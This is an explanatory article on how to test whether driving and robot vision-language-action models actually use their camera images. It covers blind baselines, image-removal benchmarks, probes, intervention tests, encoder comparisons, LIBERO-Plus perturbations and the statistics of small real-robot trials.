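A detector can be scored on the boxes it returns, but an end-to-end driving model may return only a path, and a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, may return only a sentence. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) usually return a short written explanation and then a path. A tester can grade the path or the sentence, but either may be good for reasons that have little to do with the camera images.

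If a model that outputs no objects plans a path into a stopped car, there are three possible explanations. The model may not have registered the car, or it may be unable to generate a path that stops in time. It may also have registered the car and be able to stop, but the information has too little influence on the path. Each fault needs a different repair, and a collision count doesn't show which one caused the failure. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish the three in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*.

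### Planning without cameras

The simplest check is to remove the sensor input. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network on the car's past path, speed and similar data, with no camera or lidar. It planned about as well as models with full perception, and its average distance from the human driver's path (the L2 error) was about 20% lower.

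Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past path came from a human driver and that competing models did not receive it. Their own blind network, Ego-MLP, gets only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, which they call ego status, and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two camera-based models, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed. The table gives averages over plans of one, two and three seconds:

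| Model | Cameras | Ego status | L2 error | Collisions | Paths crossing a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

The blind network did about as well as the best camera-based models on the two usual metrics, L2 error and collisions. It did worse on a kerb metric, which Li and colleagues added because the usual two barely penalise a path that leaves the road.

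Blind planning works this well because in most recorded driving, the car keeps doing what it was already doing. About 74% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s and the driver brakes gently at 1 m/s², a prediction of constant speed is off by only 0.5 m after one second and 4.5 m after three. Ego status also reflects what the human driver saw. A driver who has started braking for a red light has already changed the car's acceleration, so a network that continues the braking appears to respond to the light. And since the human driver didn't hit anything, a path close to the human's rarely does either.

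Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images. Its detection score (NDS) fell from 45.5 to zero, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m, and they concluded that planning was largely unaffected. This holds for the average error, but the collision rate for three-second plans nearly doubled, from 0.67% to 1.21%, so the images mattered in a small number of frames.

Halving the speed reported to VAD, with the images unchanged, raised the L2 error to 3.19 m. Some reaction to speed is correct, because a slower car covers less ground. But the images still showed the true motion, and it is worrying that they did so little to correct the false reading.

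Newer models also make little use of the images. *PixelPilot* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading vision-language-action models had an L2 error of 1.98 when ego status was removed, compared with 0.36 when the images were masked. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) replaced a trained vision-language planner's images with a contradictory scene and found so little effect that it calls the planning "effectively visually inert".

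A blind baseline shows how much of a score a model could get without perception, so every open-loop planning result should include one. Closed-loop tests need one too, as the car without sensors on Bench2Drive showed. Testing only on scenes where perception matters would be even better, but recordings contain few of them. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes for frames in which the car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, and found only a handful.

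### Questions with the picture removed

Developers often test vision-language models by asking them questions about a scene. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built a benchmark called DriveBench to check whether the answers come from the images. It has 20,498 question-and-answer pairs, and it tests models under three kinds of condition:

- With clean images, the score combines what the model gets from the picture with what it can guess.
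- With corrupted images, such as foggy or blurred ones, a stable score could mean that the model is robust or that it wasn't relying on the image.
- With text only (the image is completely black), whatever score remains comes from the wording of the question and general knowledge.

The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The perception questions ask how an object is moving, and guessing at random would score about 33%. The behaviour questions ask what the ego vehicle will do next, and guessing would score 25%.

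| | Perception, clean | Perception, no image | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3 | – | 69.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |

GPT-4o did as well on the perception questions without the image as with it. The questions give the camera and the object's pixel coordinates, which help a model guess how the object is moving. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" throughout the corruption tests, whatever the image contained. The team drew its questions from the DriveLM dataset, where about 79% of the behaviour answers were "going straight". It resampled them so that a model would score lower by always giving that answer.

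The behaviour results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o was already close to chance with the image, so removing it could hardly lower the score.

The bigger Qwen2-VL model's large drop on perception is also ambiguous. Its score of 23.5% is well below what random guessing would produce. The model may have declined to answer, which is the right response to a black image but counts as a mistake. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in the question, several models started replying that they couldn't tell, and their accuracy fell. A better test would score refusals separately.

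These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites two 2026 benchmarks for conditions that DriveBench covers only briefly, USB for unstructured scenes and AWDB for winter weather.

### How far away, and in which direction?

A car's planner needs distances in metres to decide when to brake, but current models are much better at comparing distances than at estimating them. In *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B answered 87.8% of multiple-choice distance questions correctly but only 47.7% of those that required a number. The gap exaggerates the difference in skill, because guessing helps only on multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.4 scored 56.3% on a different set of distance questions in *DM-KG* (2026), a paper on street-view images.

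Models can do worse on direction. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026) tested a vision-language model on 290 questions about relative direction in ARKitScenes, a set of scans. The model scored 25.9% with images and 28.3% without them, while chance was 29.3%. With so few questions, these three figures are effectively the same. The model scored 73.4% when it could call a tool that calculates bearings from the positions of detected objects, and 80.0% when the tool used the true positions.

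*ScenePilot-4K* (2026) brings such questions to driving by measuring errors in distance and angle relative to the ego vehicle. It reports these as relative errors, which need careful interpretation. If the scoring program divides each angle error by the true angle, as the metric's name suggests, reporting a car at 4 degrees instead of 2 is a 100% error, while reporting one at 42 degrees instead of 40 is a 5% error. At 60 m, the first mistake moves the car about 2 m sideways, which may put it in another lane. For distance, by contrast, relative error can make large mistakes look small, since a 25% error is 2.5 m at 10 m but 15 m at 60 m.

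### Looking inside the model

A model can answer wrongly because it failed to pick up the information or because it failed to use it, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) investigated this with linear probes in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal values. If it can separate two sets of images, the model has encoded the difference between them in an easily accessible form.

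The team used CARLA to make images that differed in only one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way a cyclist was heading. They placed the object at distances from 5 to 50 m and trained separate probes for each distance and each layer of six small models. They chose small models because a car's computer can't run the largest ones. For most tests, they trained the probes on some of CARLA's maps and tested them on another, so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorising the background.

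The probes detected the presence of an object reliably from the middle layers onwards. Orientation was much harder to detect, and none of the models encoded it explicitly, including one trained for spatial reasoning and one trained for driving. The results got worse quickly as objects moved further away, even for detecting presence.

Theodoridis and colleagues call it a perceptual failure when the probe can't find the information, and a cognitive failure when the probe can find it but the model still answers wrongly. Fixing a perceptual failure means working on the image-processing part or its training data, while fixing a cognitive failure means working on how the model connects images to language.

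A probe can fail even when the layer contains the information. The team first averaged a layer's values over the whole image, which discards the locations of things. When they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, they recovered some spatial information, especially at short range.

A successful probe is also easy to overinterpret. The tester trains the probe with the right answers, so it can pick out a pattern that the rest of the model never uses. Similarly, a good classifier can find a pedestrian in the raw camera image whether or not the car responds to her. To find out whether a model uses the information, a tester has to change the scene and see what happens to the output.

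### Changing one object

In an intervention test, the model plans a path twice for the same moment, with one object added, removed or moved in between. The ego vehicle's recorded motion stays the same, so ego status can't explain any difference. For a car approaching on an otherwise empty road, the plan should respond roughly like this:

| Edit | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Add a stopped car in the ego lane | Stop before it or go around it |
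| Move that car 10 m closer | If stopping, stop about 10 m earlier |
| Move it to a parking bay | Return almost to the plan for the empty road |
| Remove a parked car across the road | No real change |

The last two rows matter as much as the first two, because a model that brakes after any edit would pass a test that only added hazards. Editing something irrelevant, such as a patch of wall, also helps measure how much the editing itself changes the plan.

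Cercola and colleagues ran the first kind of test on Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes a short explanation and generates a 6.4-second path. They built pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood 8 to 30 m ahead. A linear decoder given the model's visual data could distinguish the two versions almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. (AUC is the probability that the decoder scores a random scene with an obstacle higher than a random scene without one.) Yet 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle.

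To find out whether the model could produce a safe stop at all, the team added a constraint while it was generating each path, without retraining it. The constraint pushed the path towards stopping before the obstacle. They first supplied the obstacle's exact position, then an estimate read from the model's own visual data:

| Source of the constraint | Paths hitting the obstacle, first six sites | Six new sites |
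|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Exact position | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Estimate from the model's visual data | 16.3% | 11.7% |

Given the exact position, the model failed at the first six sites only when the obstacle was 8 m away, too close for the car to stop. The model could therefore plan a stop, and its visual data contained enough information to trigger one. Cercola and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in the link between the visual data and the planning.

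The failure also occurred in closed loop. In one set of 24 reconstructed scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle ahead, Alpamayo-1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the vehicle in 13. It hit none when the constraint was on throughout and the exact position was supplied.

The evidence that perception was working is weaker than an AUC of 0.998 suggests, because telling an obstacle from an empty road is easier than telling a stopped car from a moving one, which a braking decision requires. The decoder stopped working when the team moved from CARLA to the reconstructed scenes. After refitting, it was still better at distinguishing vehicles from empty road than stopped vehicles from moving ones. Part of what looks like a broken link could therefore be a perception problem.

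The team also analysed 273 moments from real drives. The planned travel distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object in front. But most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none required braking, so there was often no reason for the plan to depend on how far away they were.

A metric for these tests can also reward the wrong behaviour. When Cercola and colleagues repeatedly fed the same frame to VaVAM, a driving model that receives video but no ego status, it hit no obstacles because its planned paths had become too short to reach them. Checking that the car still makes progress on the empty road would reveal this.

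### Removing objects from real images

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited real recordings. They took the object that a model had named as the reason for its action, erased it from every camera frame along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. Erasing the shadow matters because the model could otherwise use it to infer that the object was there.

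All three models that Manalu and colleagues tested this way stopped mentioning the erased object, which suggests that the models' explanations depend on the images. The paths did not always follow the new explanations. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation switched from "nudge right" to "nudge left", but the path hardly moved. The researchers found such cases by inspection and don't report how common they are.

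They also kept the images the same and changed the explanation. Changing Alpamayo-1.5's decision in the text moved its path at most 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler affected two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, more than changing its meaning did. Blanking the cameras gives a convenient baseline, but its effect varies between models, so even a tiny effect of the text will look large in a model that barely responds to its cameras.

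A third test checked whether each model's path matched its explanation. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side named in its explanation in only 71 of 155 cases, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA on one dataset. The test may undercount Alpamayo-1.5's matches, because a car that nudges left around a parked van on a road that bends right still ends up on the right. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane would avoid this problem.

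### Boxes as an extra output

Many end-to-end models can also output objects, which testers can score. UniAD and VAD, for example, detect objects and map the road as well as planning a path. But these outputs can fail completely while the plan hardly changes, as happened when VAD was given blank images. A model can also detect an object correctly without its planner using the detection.

Tang and colleagues designed PixelPilot to tie its planned path more closely to the objects it detects. The model first writes out boxes for those objects, then reasons about them, chooses an action such as "decelerate", and plans a path in the image. Each step takes the earlier ones as input, and training rewards correct intermediate results as well as a good path. This should encourage the model to rely on its boxes but doesn't guarantee it. AutoVLA also takes its written reasoning as input when it plans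 a path, yet the meaning of that reasoning has little effect on the path. A tester could check whether PixelPilot relies on its boxes by deleting or moving one before the model plans its path, then comparing the new path with the original.

### Do separate perception scores still matter?

Grading a car's perception may seem unnecessary if a tester can measure how well the car drives. Li and colleagues say one motive for end-to-end driving is to judge perception "as a means to an end (planning)". *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* argues similarly against dividing a system into modules, since a detector may be optimised for metrics only weakly connected to planning. For example, training a model to draw precise boxes around parked cars 50 m away could use up its limited capacity on details that never affect the drive.

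An experiment by Li and colleagues seems to support this. They added a mapping task to a simple camera-based planner that received no ego status:

| | Planner alone | With mapping task |
|---|---|---|
| L2 error | 0.55 m | 0.96 m |
| Collisions, all scenes | 0.59% | 0.89% |
| Collisions, going straight | 0.40% | 0.91% |
| Collisions, turning | 2.25% | 0.78% |
| Paths crossing a kerb | 4.26% | 2.60% |

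Learning to map the road made the planner worse on the two usual metrics, but it cut collisions in turns by about two thirds and also kept more paths on the road. Turns make up only 13% of the evaluation data, so the average mostly reflects driving straight. Whether mapping helped depends on which scenes and metrics the tester considers important, and perception scores involve the same kind of choice.

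The main argument for keeping separate scores is that they help developers diagnose failures. Theodoridis and colleagues accept that perceptual and cognitive failures have much the same effect on the car, but a developer needs to know which one to fix. The survey that criticises detection metrics also acknowledges that failures in separate modules are relatively easy to interpret. Outcome scores have gaps too. Yang and colleagues list coarse closed-loop metrics and a shortage of tests on real vehicles among the main difficulties in evaluating end-to-end models.

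Perception tests also matter for safety because they can reveal faults that driving tests miss. If a model can't detect cyclists at night and its simulated routes contain none, the fault won't affect its driving score, but a few hundred labelled night images of cyclists would reveal it in minutes. A bad perception result is more informative here than a good one. If neither the model's object output nor any probe detects a cyclist, the plan is unlikely to take her into account. Even if one does, the plan may not use that information, and only an intervention or a driving test will show whether it does.

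Limiting the perception score to relevant objects would answer much of the complaint about irrelevant detail. The score should cover the objects whose removal would change a safe driver's plan. If it covered only the objects whose removal changes the model's own plan, it would leave out every hazard the model ignores, including the obstacles that Alpamayo-1.5 drove into.

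## What do tests on robots other than cars show?

Many robot arms run on models like those in the previous section, which turn camera images into movements without listing any objects. To process the images, developers usually start with a visual encoder, a network that turns each image into a set of numbers and has already been trained on a large collection of images. Choosing an encoder for a robot is therefore much like choosing a detector for a car.

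### Does better image recognition make a better robot?

In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) tested whether the outputs of vision models help software agents act. They trained agents to drive a car, ride a dirt bike and fight opponents in video games. Some agents received only the game's image, while others also received perfect depth maps, object labels and similar information. The extra information roughly doubled the success rate in driving and biking in new areas, and depth and labels helped most. It gave no such advantage on routes from training, where all the driving and biking agents succeeded at least 94% of the time.

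This shows that correct vision outputs are useful, but not that the encoder with the higher benchmark score will make the better robot. Researchers usually test that as follows:

1. Take several pretrained encoders and freeze them, so that training the robot can't change them.
2. Train the same control policy, the network that chooses the movements, on top of each encoder with the same demonstrations.
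3. Run every version on the same tasks and count the successes.
4. Compare the success rates with a vision score, often the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe trained on the frozen encoder.

Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, used steps 1 to 3 to build CortexBench, a set of 17 simulated tasks that includes navigation as well as manipulation. The table shows success rates for some of them:

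| Encoder | Robot hand | Robot arm | Find a named object | Find a photographed place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 73.3% | 96.0% | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| MVP (large) | 53.3% | 87.5% | 55.0% | 68.1% |
| CLIP | 47.3% | 75.5% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| Untrained network | 2.0% | 0.5% | 19.2% | 42.1% |

R3M, which learned from first-person videos, was the best of these encoders at manipulation but did worse than an untrained network at finding a place shown in a photo. The team's own encoder, VC-1, had the best average but wasn't the best on every task. Researchers still use parts of CortexBench. *IronViT* (2026), for example, compares frozen encoders on seven of its manipulation tasks.

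Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, tested 15 encoders on ten simulated tasks in which the scene changed after training, with new lighting, new textures or up to nine distracting objects. Encoders designed for manipulation were no more robust to these changes than ordinary ones. The success rate of one manipulation encoder fell from 40% to 7%.

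Among transformer encoders, ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of success in the changed scenes. A better predictor was how closely the encoder's attention, the weight it gives to each part of an image, matched the outlines of objects. Burns and colleagues measured this match with the Jaccard index, another name for IoU.

### What do newer comparisons show?

The link with object outlines has not held up well in other settings. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, tested nine encoders in three simulators, one of which imitates two different robots. They ran each policy 100 times per task and calculated how strongly several vision scores correlated with success:

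| Simulator | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Depth | State prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.59 | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| RoboCasa | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | −0.66 | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | −0.25 | 0.05 | −0.48 | 0.69 |

State prediction is a score the team devised. A single linear layer takes the frozen encoder's output and predicts values the simulator already records, such as each object's position, orientation and size, the lighting, and the angles of the robot's joints. The score averages accuracy over all of these.

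State prediction was the only one of these scores with a clearly positive correlation in every simulator. But estimates from only nine encoders are imprecise. The 95% interval around the MetaWorld correlation of 0.69 runs from about 0.05 to 0.93, so the MetaWorld results can't show that state prediction is better than ImageNet accuracy. The team also tested five of the encoders on a real arm, with 100 trials for each of two tasks, and found a similar correlation between simulated state prediction and real success.

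*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 encoders on 24 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with 150 trials per task. Across encoders with comparable published scores, ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation with success of only 0.07 on the RoboCasa tasks and 0.38 on the RoboTwin tasks. DINOv3 is better than its predecessor, DINOv2, at labelling the pixels of ordinary photographs, but at the standard model size its success rate on RoboTwin was 30%, compared with 49% for DINOv2.

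One experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests why recognition scores predict robot performance so poorly. An encoder divides each image into a grid of patches and describes each one. When the team replaced these descriptions with their average, DINOv2's success rate on RoboCasa fell from 32% to 10%. The average may still be enough to recognise a mug, but a robot also needs the mug's location to grasp it.

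Liang and colleagues found a better predictor of success, the error of a small network that uses the encoder's output at two moments to predict how the robot's commanded position changed. On RoboTwin, this error had a correlation of −0.75 with success, and the five encoders with the lowest error included one whose success rate was within half a percentage point of the best. On RoboCasa, choosing the five encoders with the lowest error worked worse than choosing five at random.

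Tests of frozen encoders also leave out the retraining that many developers do. On RoboTwin, policies using frozen VGGT-Ω and DINOv2 encoders succeeded 50% and 49% of the time. When Liang and colleagues trained each encoder together with its policy, the rates rose to 76% and 52%.

More demonstrations can also weaken the link. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) proposes a score that needs no policy training and compares it with published success rates for 14 frozen encoders on 21 tasks. The score's correlation with success was 0.68 when the policies had learned from few demonstrations, but 0.24 when they had learned from the most. The paper suggests that a policy with more examples can make up for a weaker encoder.

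### What happens when the scene changes?

Vision-language-action models for robots take in images and a written instruction and return movements. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, where recent models succeed well over 90% of the time. But as *APT* (2026) explains, LIBERO's tests use the same tasks, objects and style of instruction as its training data.

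Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven things about these tasks, one at a time:

- camera position, by moving the main camera up to twice as far away, moving it around the scene, or turning it by 2 to 10 degrees;
- the arm's starting pose;
- the wording of the instruction, which a language model rewrote;
- lighting, including its colour, direction and shadows;
- the textures of the table and the background;
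- image noise, such as blur;
- the layout, by adding objects or moving the target.

The table gives success rates for three models and a version of one of them without a wrist camera:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
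| Instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

The four models score within three points of each other on the original tasks, but up to 55 points apart when the camera moves. The ordinary LIBERO score therefore indicates how well a model repeats familiar tasks in familiar scenes, but is little help in predicting which model would still work in another laboratory.

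Some of the changes move the camera around the scene by as much as 75 degrees, far more than an accidental knock would, though Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. The team based the benchmark's five difficulty levels on how often four models failed rather than on the size of the change, so the levels don't help a developer judge how large a change is.

Later models do better, but their success rates still drop sharply when the camera moves. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% success on the original tasks and 96.2% with a new starting pose, but 60.9% when the camera moves and 58.4% when the layout changes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that is almost unaffected by lighting changes, with 98.3% success, but succeeds only 69.7% of the time with a moved camera. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses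 less than two percentage points to new lighting, backgrounds or image noise, but camera changes cut its success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%.

A single total can hide failures like these. In *RoboSeed* (2026), one model scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% over all 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus. The second score depends on the mix of variants. *DIVA* (2026) reports that 1,599 variants change the camera and 1,076 change the background, so failing on camera changes lowers the total more than failing equally often on background changes.

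Training on varied scenes can raise the score considerably. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra demonstrations with changes like those in the test. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. As with the corruption suites for driving, a high score is weaker evidence of robustness if the model was trained on the same kinds of change.

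Changes can also do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. For example, a robot that keeps 80% of its successes in new lighting and 70% with a moved camera would keep 56% with both if the two effects were independent. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each pair of changes they tested, and OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than it would have if the effects were independent.

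### Do the models use the images and instructions?

Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm. To check whether this was because the models understood language well, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they then changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the model often carried on with the original task.

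The models seem to memorize positions in a similar way. Several performed well with extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target moved. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested this with 50 trials per task. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded after the objects changed places, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. *RageVLA* (2026) concludes that strong LIBERO models have learned to replay trajectories.

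That can't be the whole explanation, because success fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera. With only the main camera black, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. A black image is unlike anything in the training data, so the drop doesn't show exactly how the models use their cameras. Still, the result differs from that of the driving models that planned almost as well with blank images. The difference is probably because a robot arm has to reach a particular object.

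### Does success in simulation predict success on a real robot?

All the perturbation results above come from simulation. To check whether such results hold on real robots, researchers run the same policies in simulation and in the real world and compare the success rates. They usually report the Pearson correlation between the two sets of success rates and the mean maximum rank violation, both of which *SimFoundry* (2026) defines. The rank violation is larger when the simulator misorders policies whose real success rates are far apart.

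Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time on a real robot, but 70%, 50% and 52% in simulation. The simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 5 points. The largest ranking error is therefore 0 points for the first policy and 5 points for each of the other two, which averages to 3.3. A developer who used this simulator to choose between any two of these policies would lose at most 5 points of real success rate.

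The published correlations are high. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated picking with 752 real picking tasks and found a correlation of 0.96, though its results for opening and closing things were less certain. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *DREAM* (2026) reports 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, with no ranking mistakes, but it ranked only three policies, and a random order would be right one time in six.

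Simulated success rates can also be too high or too low even when they correlate well with real ones. In *DREAM*, simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real ones. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), they were slightly higher.

Precise tasks are harder to simulate. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results on general tasks, but 0.74 after adding three tasks that require precision. In one of them, the robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials but never in simulation. These correlations compare one policy across different tasks, so they show how well simulation predicts which tasks are hard, but not how well it predicts which of two policies is better.

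### How much can 20 trials show?

Tests on real robots are often small. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* used 20 starting positions per task. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used 16 to 27 trials for each saved version of a policy, and gives the small number of trials as one reason some of its simulated and real results differ.

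If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, its observed success rate is 80%. The 95% interval for its true rate, calculated with Wilson's method for binomial data, runs from about 58% to 92%. More trials narrow it slowly:

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 of 500 | 76% to 83% |

Comparing two robots is harder still. If one robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, a second robot with 20 trials would have to succeed in 9 or fewer for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 80% and 60% requires about 80 trials of each robot.

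Burns and colleagues checked their simulated results on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver. The robot succeeded in 4 of 10 trials with one encoder and in none with the other. This difference may be due to chance, since Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05.

These calculations treat the trained policy as fixed. When a developer compares two designs, retraining them with different random seeds may change the result. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) tested whether one component of ACT, a widely used robot policy, improves success. The component seemed to help with three seeds, but with ten the average gain was 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7.0 to 13.6. For its main comparison, *HIVE-Bench* trained each combination of encoder and policy once, so its many trials measure each trained policy well but leave some doubt about small gaps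 between encoders.

### Which lessons match driving?

In both driving and robotics, a vision score predicts performance better when it measures something the controller needs. Detection scores correlated well with driving performance in the study of 16 detectors, and state prediction scores predicted robot arm performance better than image recognition scores did. In both fields, testing only on familiar scenes also misses weaknesses. Moving the camera in LIBERO-Plus causes the kind of failure that Zhu and colleagues found when they moved a detector to a different car.

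A car needs to know how far away things are and how fast they are moving so that it can avoid them, whereas a robot arm has to touch things in the right place. A gripper that opens to 8 cm has only 1 cm to spare on each side of a 6 cm mug, while the strictest nuScenes matching test allows an error of 50 cm.

The useful measurements vary even between robots. When Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues checked each part of their state score separately, gripper position best predicted the ranking of encoders for the simulated Google robot, and object orientation best predicted it for the WidowX arm. Simulators for manipulation also have to reproduce friction and the way soft objects bend, which matter much less for a car that doesn't collide with anything.

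Real trials are also much cheaper and safer to repeat with an arm than with a car. A tester can put the same carrot in the same place 100 times, and a failed grasp rarely hurts anyone. Road tests of a fleet's safety can take hundreds of millions of miles. A few hundred trials with an arm can show which of two policies is better at a task, at least with the camera, lighting and table used in those trials.
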